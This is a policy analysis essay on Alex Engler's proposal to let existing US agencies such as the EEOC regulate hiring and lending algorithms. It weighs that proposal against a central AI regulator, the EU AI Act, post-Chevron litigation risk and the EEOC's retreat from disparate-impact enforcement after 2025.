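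Those figures probably leave out most of the review by subpoena. If that review took a year, an average rule would arrive 3.5 to five years after the investigation began, which could easily be under a different president. Sharma and Rozenshtein warn that a new administration can change an agency's priorities and disrupt its work. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) predicts that algorithms will advance faster than agencies can complete the research and procedure a rule requires. Such advances matter more for a rule that prescribes a particular accuracy test than for one that requires disclosure or record-keeping.

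Engler says rulemaking may need to be faster and suggests, among other things, exempting the new subpoenas from the Paperwork Reduction Act. Officials told GAO that this law was one of two that generally required the most resources. But his exemption would speed up only the collection of evidence. The final rule's record-keeping requirements would presumably still need clearance, and the agency would still face economic analysis, White House review and lawsuits.

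He also suggests Congress could order agencies to write rules for a list of categories. Congress has already tried this with software that estimates home values for mortgages. It ordered quality standards in 2010, but the agencies did not propose them until June 2023, according to the Federal Register's *Quality Control Standards for Automated Valuation Models* (2024). The six agencies' final rule took effect in October 2025. A list would therefore need enforceable deadlines.

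The same rule supports Engler's case for regulating vendors. Some commenters wanted the rule to cover developers of valuation software, because lenders do not control how the models work. The agencies replied that the statute applied to mortgage originators and issuers of mortgage-backed securities, and that these companies could work with their vendors to comply. A CASC rule could bind the developers directly.

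### The rule in court

A vendor could ask a court to strike down the final rule. For 40 years, the doctrine of *Chevron* deference required judges to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear statute. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2024) ended that doctrine and held that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means.

*Loper Bright* still leaves room for a law like the one Engler proposes. The Court recognized that Congress can expressly let an agency define a term, or regulate within limits set by flexible words such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". A judge then decides where the agency's discretion ends and checks that the agency reasoned properly within those limits. Even the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, accepts in its *Amicus Brief Relentless Inc. v. Department of Commerce* that Congress can delegate the power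 to define terms. The decision may therefore strengthen the case for new legislation, because an agency that stretches a 1964 statute to cover software can no longer count on courts to defer to its interpretation.

A CASC rule's survival in court would depend on how Congress drafted the law. Judges would still defer to the EEOC's factual findings, such as how many applicants a category of software had scored. But they would decide what "affect" means unless Congress gave that job to the agency. Whether a category meets the threshold could depend, for example, on whether software "affects" applicants when a recruiter never opens its ranking of them. Engler wanted clearer definitions, especially of "risk of harms".

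The requirement of existing authority would be the most open to legal challenge, because it depends on older statutes. If the EEOC designated software that decides who sees a job advertisement, for example, a judge would determine independently whether employment law already covered that activity, even if the new statute clearly defined everything else.

The agency would also have to show that its reasoning was sound. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* quotes the Supreme Court's test, under which a rule fails if the agency ignored an important aspect of the problem or gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence. Subpoenaed records would help the EEOC meet this test, since it could base a standard on how real products had performed. A lawsuit could still delay the rule, and Sharma and Rozenshtein expect that the end of *Chevron* could bring more such lawsuits.

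### Monitoring and enforcement

In the fourth stage, the EEOC would keep using subpoenas to check compliance, decide whether the rule needed updating, and sue companies that broke it. The storage requirement would be especially useful here because staff could test the version of a model that had rejected a particular group of applicants.

New York City's law on hiring software shows how this stage can fail. In December 2025 the state comptroller, who audits public bodies, concluded that the city's enforcement was "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The problems included poor handling of complaints and inaccurate reviews of employers' compliance.

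The EEOC would depend less on complaints because it could demand a vendor's records on its own initiative. It would still need people who could judge those records correctly. Engler acknowledges that his proposal does not provide them, and suggests larger agency budgets, programmes to hire technologists, or a central group of experts that several agencies could share.

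## Should existing agencies regulate AI, or a single new one?

Engler wanted the agency that already regulates a kind of decision to also regulate the software now used to help make it. He told FedScoop that if Congress gave these powers to an AI regulator, two government bodies would oversee the same process, "depending on whether it's done by a human or an algorithm". Many decisions involve both. For example, a program might rank 400 applicants, and a recruiter might then interview the top 20 and reject most of them. The AI regulator would examine the ranking and the EEOC would examine the interviews, but a rejected applicant may not know which stage led to the rejection.

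In his August 2023 Brookings paper, *A comprehensive and distributed approach to AI regulation*, Engler adds that a central regulator would lack existing agencies' knowledge of their fields. He also argues that its workload would keep growing as algorithms spread, while the existing agencies' workloads shrank.

His best example of that knowledge appears in a November 2022 article for Brookings. HUD had led several agencies in a plan against unfair property appraisals, which reduce the wealth of Black and Latino families. The plan called for regulating automated valuation software, which makes larger errors in mostly Black neighbourhoods, but as one part of a problem that also involves human appraisers. A regulator responsible only for algorithms would have had less reason to look at the rest of the problem. Engler also expected agencies to work harder on problems they had chosen themselves,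 and to build expertise by taking on one kind of system at a time.

An agency that chooses which problems to address can also ignore some. In the same article, Engler found no federal work on the algorithms that set many students' college costs, little on workplace surveillance, and almost none on law enforcement's use of AI.

### A narrower change of mind than it seems

In late 2020, Engler had argued in Brookings that the US needed a new technology regulator or a larger FTC because of the industry's size. The digital economy made up over 9% of GDP, more than finance, and had grown quickly while remaining largely unregulated.

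By 2023 Engler was arguing against a central regulator for algorithms, but this position overlaps with his 2020 one. The 2020 article dealt with the whole technology sector, and in it he already wanted the EEOC and other existing agencies to enforce the law against algorithms in their own fields. In the 2023 paper he still thought a new agency was worth considering for data privacy and online platforms. He also told FedScoop that his proposal did not address the existence of large AI models, and that a central body might do useful work his plan left out. In 2023 he rejected giving such a body authority over hiring, credit and housing decisions as well, which the 2020 article had neither proposed nor ruled out.

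### The contrast with Europe

Engler often compared the American approach with the European Union's AI Act, which he analysed while it was still a draft. His 2023 comparison for Brookings, *The EU and U.S. diverge on AI regulation*, describes a list of "high-risk" uses that included hiring, worker management, and access to education and financial services. Systems for these uses would have to meet standards for data quality, accuracy, robustness and non-discrimination, and have documentation and human oversight. Providers would attest that their systems complied and enter them in a public database. Fines could reach 6% of a company's worldwide turnover.

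Engler objected to writing fairly uniform rules for elevators, medical devices, hiring systems and mortgage approvals all at once. He reasoned that because an algorithm can help make almost any decision, universal rules for algorithms come close to universal rules for decisions. He also feared that European regulators would suddenly have to oversee whole sectors without time to learn. The CASC approach would let an agency study one category before regulating it, and Congress would not have to keep a list of high-risk systems up to date.

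The draft Act was less centralised than this contrast suggests, because it centralised the requirements more than the regulators. It left medical devices, vehicles and toys within their existing approval processes, and national regulators would have helped apply the other rules. Engler also acknowledged that European regulators would have clear investigatory powers, whereas no American agency in any sector could enforce all the principles that the White House had endorsed. He advised the EU to let regulators adapt its requirements to each sector, and suggested that US agencies might need subpoena and rulemaking powers. The CASC proposal followed a few months later.

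### The case for a new regulator

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, argues in Brookings' *Artificial intelligence is another reason for a new digital agency* that sector-by-sector action by separate agencies does not amount to a national policy. Each agency works from its own statute, and the FTC's main one dates from 1914. The new agency he proposes would identify a risk, bring in industry experts to help draft a code of conduct, decide whether the code was adequate, and penalise companies that broke it. Wheeler accepts that existing agencies would still handle specific effects in their sectors, but does not explain how a new code for hiring software, for example, would fit with the EEOC's rules.

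Wheeler's argument is more persuasive for technology that is not confined to one sector. In his comparison with Europe, Engler describes a developer who rents remote access to another company's large language model and adapts it to analyse job applicants' cover letters. The developer is responsible for the finished product but may struggle to ensure that the underlying model is robust or explainable. Under the CASC approach, the EEOC could regulate the cover-letter product. But if lenders and landlords used products built on the same model, three agencies might have to investigate it separately, and none would have a reason to look for dangers unrelated to jobs, loans or housing. *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Arbel, Tokson and Lin, 2024) addresses this wider problem of the risks of AI as a technology rather than in particular applications.

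Mark MacCarthy, another Brookings writer, wanted both approaches. In *Congress Should Regulate Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he urged Congress to move Engler's idea "to the top of its agenda". But he pointed out that stronger powers for existing agencies do not address harms that no law yet covers, such as some invasions of privacy and political manipulation. For those he wanted new laws, and a digital regulator for search, social media, online shopping, app stores and advertising technology. This is compatible with Engler's 2023 position, and it avoids having two regulators for one hiring decision as long as the new body stays out of hiring. That limit would be hard to apply to job platforms, because an algorithm that ranks vacancies or candidates is both a platform's recommendation system and part of recruitment.

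### Agreement on the regulator, disagreement on the powers

The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, also opposes an AI agency. Its paper *The Problem with AI Licensing & an “FDA for Algorithms”* (2023) argues that a new agency makes sense only if it concentrates expertise that the government lacks. AI has a common core of technical knowledge, but judging its use in policing takes different policy expertise from judging its use in music, and dozens of agencies already have that expertise. An agency with authority over every use of AI would therefore regulate the whole economy. The authors also expect large AI companies to help write the first rules and shape them in ways that raise their rivals' costs.

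The concern about capture also applies to existing agencies. R Street says the risk is highest in regulators that make rules for a single industry, and several agencies on Engler's list, such as the banking regulators, fit that description fairly well.

Like Engler, R Street would look first to existing agencies to fill any gaps, but it opposes mandatory audits. It argues that there is no scientifically correct way to rank values such as accuracy and privacy against each other, and that AI systems change so often that many audits would be obsolete before they were finished. The objection about obsolescence counts mainly against requiring approval before release, which Engler does not propose. The objection about ranking values applies directly to his rules on performance and discrimination. For instance, an agency might have to decide how much predictive accuracy a hiring model should lose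 to narrow a gap in pass rates, which subpoenaed data could not settle.

### Reception in Congress

Engler expected some Senate offices to consider his proposal seriously. Majority Leader Chuck Schumer was about to begin a series of forums on AI, and Engler told FedScoop that there was "an appetite for some new ideas". The result was modest, according to *Taking Further Agency Action on AI* (2024), by Governing for Impact and the Center for American Progress. Eight closed-door forums led to a white paper in May 2024, which said that existing consumer protection and civil rights laws needed to apply consistently to AI developers, deployers and users. Engler would agree, but he argued that agencies often lacked the powers to ensure this.

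Other legislators preferred new institutions. MacCarthy describes two Senate bills that would each have created a regulator for digital companies, one from Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham and the other from Michael Bennet and Peter Welch. The Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022 would have required companies to file impact assessments with a new bureau inside the FTC. Engler thought that bill gave sector agencies too small a role.

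Cohen, Edwards and colleagues wrote in July 2026, three years after Engler's paper, that federal agencies still largely lacked the authority to monitor digital systems. Their Georgetown University concept paper, *Rebooting Administrative Enforcement for the Information Economy*, added that agencies had no explicit power to compel the technical data they needed to investigate algorithms.

Governing for Impact, a regulatory policy group, and the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, wanted agencies to act without waiting for Congress. Their report made more than 80 recommendations that agencies, from the Department of Labor to the financial regulators, could pursue under existing statutes. They still considered new legislation necessary, so they differed from Engler mainly about what to do first. Their plan could start sooner, but relying on older laws carried more legal risk,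 and they had not assessed that risk for each recommendation. The plan also depended on agencies being willing to use their existing powers.

### How agencies performed before 2025

In a 2019 executive order and White House guidance from November 2020, the first Trump administration told agencies to explain what authority they had over AI and how they planned to regulate it. Engler cites Stanford HAI's *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy* (2022), which found that only five of 41 major agencies produced the required plan. He called even that count generous because he considered only one plan thorough, the one from the Department of Health and Human Services. It identified 12 statutes that gave the department authority over AI, the information the department was collecting, and the uses of AI it expected.

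The failures included agencies that Engler would later propose to give new powers. He wrote in 2022 that the Departments of Education and Labor and HUD did not respond. The Environmental Protection Agency's answer suggested that it had no relevant authority, although it had regulated air quality models since 1978. These failures raise doubts about an argument that relies on agencies knowing their own fields. But a missing plan does not prove that an agency did nothing, since HUD ignored the request and still led the work on property appraisals. The guidance also arrived just before a change of president, and Engler made some allowance for the understaffed agencies that the Biden administration inherited.

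That administration issued its own nonbinding *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* in October 2022, with five principles that included protection against algorithmic discrimination and access to a human alternative. About a year later, Lage, Pruitt and Arnold (2024), in *Who Followed the Blueprint?*, searched the public records of 15 federal departments. Twelve had done work that matched at least one principle, but only five mentioned the document by name. Much of the work continued earlier projects or responded to executive orders, so they concluded that the *Blueprint* probably had little effect. The study probably understates what the government as a whole was doing, because it left out independent agencies such as the EEOC and the FTC, which were among the most active on algorithms. It is better evidence that White House advice did not coordinate the departments than of how much the government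 did.

Binding instructions worked better. Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates*, a later study, found that 55 agencies had published plans or written determinations about AI. Of 24 large agencies, 19 met the deadline and the rest were only weeks late. But the documents varied greatly in detail, and FedScoop reported that the researchers found agencies' budget requests for AI insufficient. Because the plans concerned agencies' own use of AI, they show that agencies can meet a clear deadline but not that they can regulate anyone else's software.

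### The EEOC after January 2025

The EEOC is Engler's main example of an agency that should have the new powers, and its recent history is the hardest test of his argument. Congress designed it as a bipartisan commission whose members serve fixed terms. In early 2025 the Trump administration dismissed two Democratic commissioners and the general counsel, according to Seyfarth's 2026 report on the agency's litigation. The dismissals left too few commissioners to exercise many of the agency's powers until a new member took office on 27 October, a date given in Mondaq's *EEOC Issues Directive to Close All Pending Charges Alleging Only Disparate Impact*.

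Much of the EEOC's work on algorithms disappeared in the same period. Seyfarth reports that the agency removed its 2022 guidance on hiring software and disability, which Engler had praised, and eliminated the jobs of many statisticians and labour economists, who would analyse a vendor's scores for signs of discrimination. The agency filed 93 lawsuits in fiscal year 2025, a record low, and Seyfarth says about three quarters of them were each brought on behalf of one person. Littler (2026) counts about 97 for the following year, plus at least a dozen court actions to enforce subpoenas. The EEOC still uses its investigative powers, then, and would presumably use stronger ones to pursue its current leaders' priorities.

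The larger change concerned disparate impact. The Supreme Court recognised disparate-impact liability in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* in 1971, and Congress wrote it into Title VII in 1991, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026). It matters particularly for algorithms because a model can disadvantage a group without anyone intending it to. In April 2025 President Trump ordered all federal agencies to give such cases low priority. The order, as quoted by Seyfarth, aimed to eliminate this liability "to the maximum degree possible".

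In September 2025 the EEOC told its offices to close every pending charge based solely on disparate impact by the end of the month. Workers would get letters allowing them to sue within 90 days, according to Franczek's *EEOC to Close All Pending Disparate Impact Investigations by September 30, 2025* (2025). The right to sue is a poor substitute for an investigation when the evidence is a vendor's model and thousands of other people's scores. One worker sued the EEOC in October, arguing that the law requires it to investigate disparate impact complaints.

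On 9 June 2026, at the request of the EEOC's chair, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the agency's interpretation of disparate impact under Title VII was unconstitutional. The opinion covers the employee selection guidelines, which contain the four-fifths rule that the auditors of both HireVue and Pymetrics had used. The Justice Department's *Justice Department Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* objects that employers could be liable for unequal outcomes whatever their likely intent, which pressed them to discriminate by race. The National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that the opinion does not amend Title VII or end private lawsuits and claims under state law. An employer that stops checking its software could still lose in court. Husch Blackwell's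 *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) reports that former EEOC leaders called the opinion a risk to employers.

The EEOC has also moved to collect less data. It voted to propose ending the reports in which employers give the demographic make-up of their workforces. *What Isn't Measured Can Be Denied* (Morrissette, 2026), an opinion article against the change, dates the vote to 21 July 2026. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that a proposal to rescind the selection guidelines has gone to the White House for review. The related duty to keep records of how hiring procedures affect different groups would also end, according to ASE's *What's New at the EEOC*. Engler wanted rules requiring companies to store more of this evidence.

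The CFPB fared at least as badly. Cohen and colleagues write that the administration "essentially dismantled" it, although it legally has some of the strongest investigative powers of any agency on Engler's list.

A single AI agency would not necessarily have done better. The president would have appointed its leaders, and the order on disparate impact would have applied to it as well. Distributing authority among existing agencies gave little protection because the order applied to every federal agency at once.

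### One agency per category, or several?

Under Engler's proposal, each designated category would have one agency with sole authority over it, so a vendor of hiring software would face one set of federal standards. But a footnote in the 2023 paper says that where fields overlap, agencies could write rules jointly, as six did for home valuation software, or sign agreements about which one is in charge.

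Cohen and colleagues object to this kind of exclusive authority, which they call the "single cop on the beat" model. If the only responsible agency decides not to enforce a law, companies can break it without consequence. They would rather give several agencies overlapping powers and accept some duplication. To limit that duplication, agencies would share a file of evidence and agree on who leads a case, much as the Justice Department and the FTC already do with mergers. In certain cases, an agency would have to publish its reasons for closing an investigation without charges. State attorneys general could also enforce the federal laws.

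They also show how companies can fall outside the rules for a sector. "Buy now, pay later" services work much like credit cards for the customer but may escape the main lending disclosure law because they are technically instalment plans. The CFPB tried to close this gap in 2024, but the government withdrew the attempt after the change of administration. Engler's requirement that an agency already have authority over a decision would leave such gaps in place.

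What happened at the EEOC supports Cohen and colleagues' position on enforcement. If the EEOC had designated hiring software in 2024 and held exclusive authority over it, no other agency could have enforced the rule once the EEOC lost interest. A second federal agency might not have helped, since the president's order covered it too, but a state attorney general could have gone to court. Engler's concern about duplication is more convincing for writing rules, because a vendor cannot easily build one product that meets two conflicting accuracy standards. Congress could give one agency the sole right to set the standard for a category and let states enforce it. Engler's suggested addition of a private right to sue would provide another check.

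*Governing AI Without Agencies* is more pessimistic about government. It argues that court rulings against agencies, and swings in policy between presidents, will make industry self-regulation a main form of AI governance in the near term. Companies would join organisations that write binding rules, audit their members and punish violations, with federal support such as purchasing requirements. Such a body might outlast a change of president. But its members would fund it and could influence how strict it was, the same weakness Engler found in private audits in 2021. Antitrust law also limits what competitors may agree among themselves.
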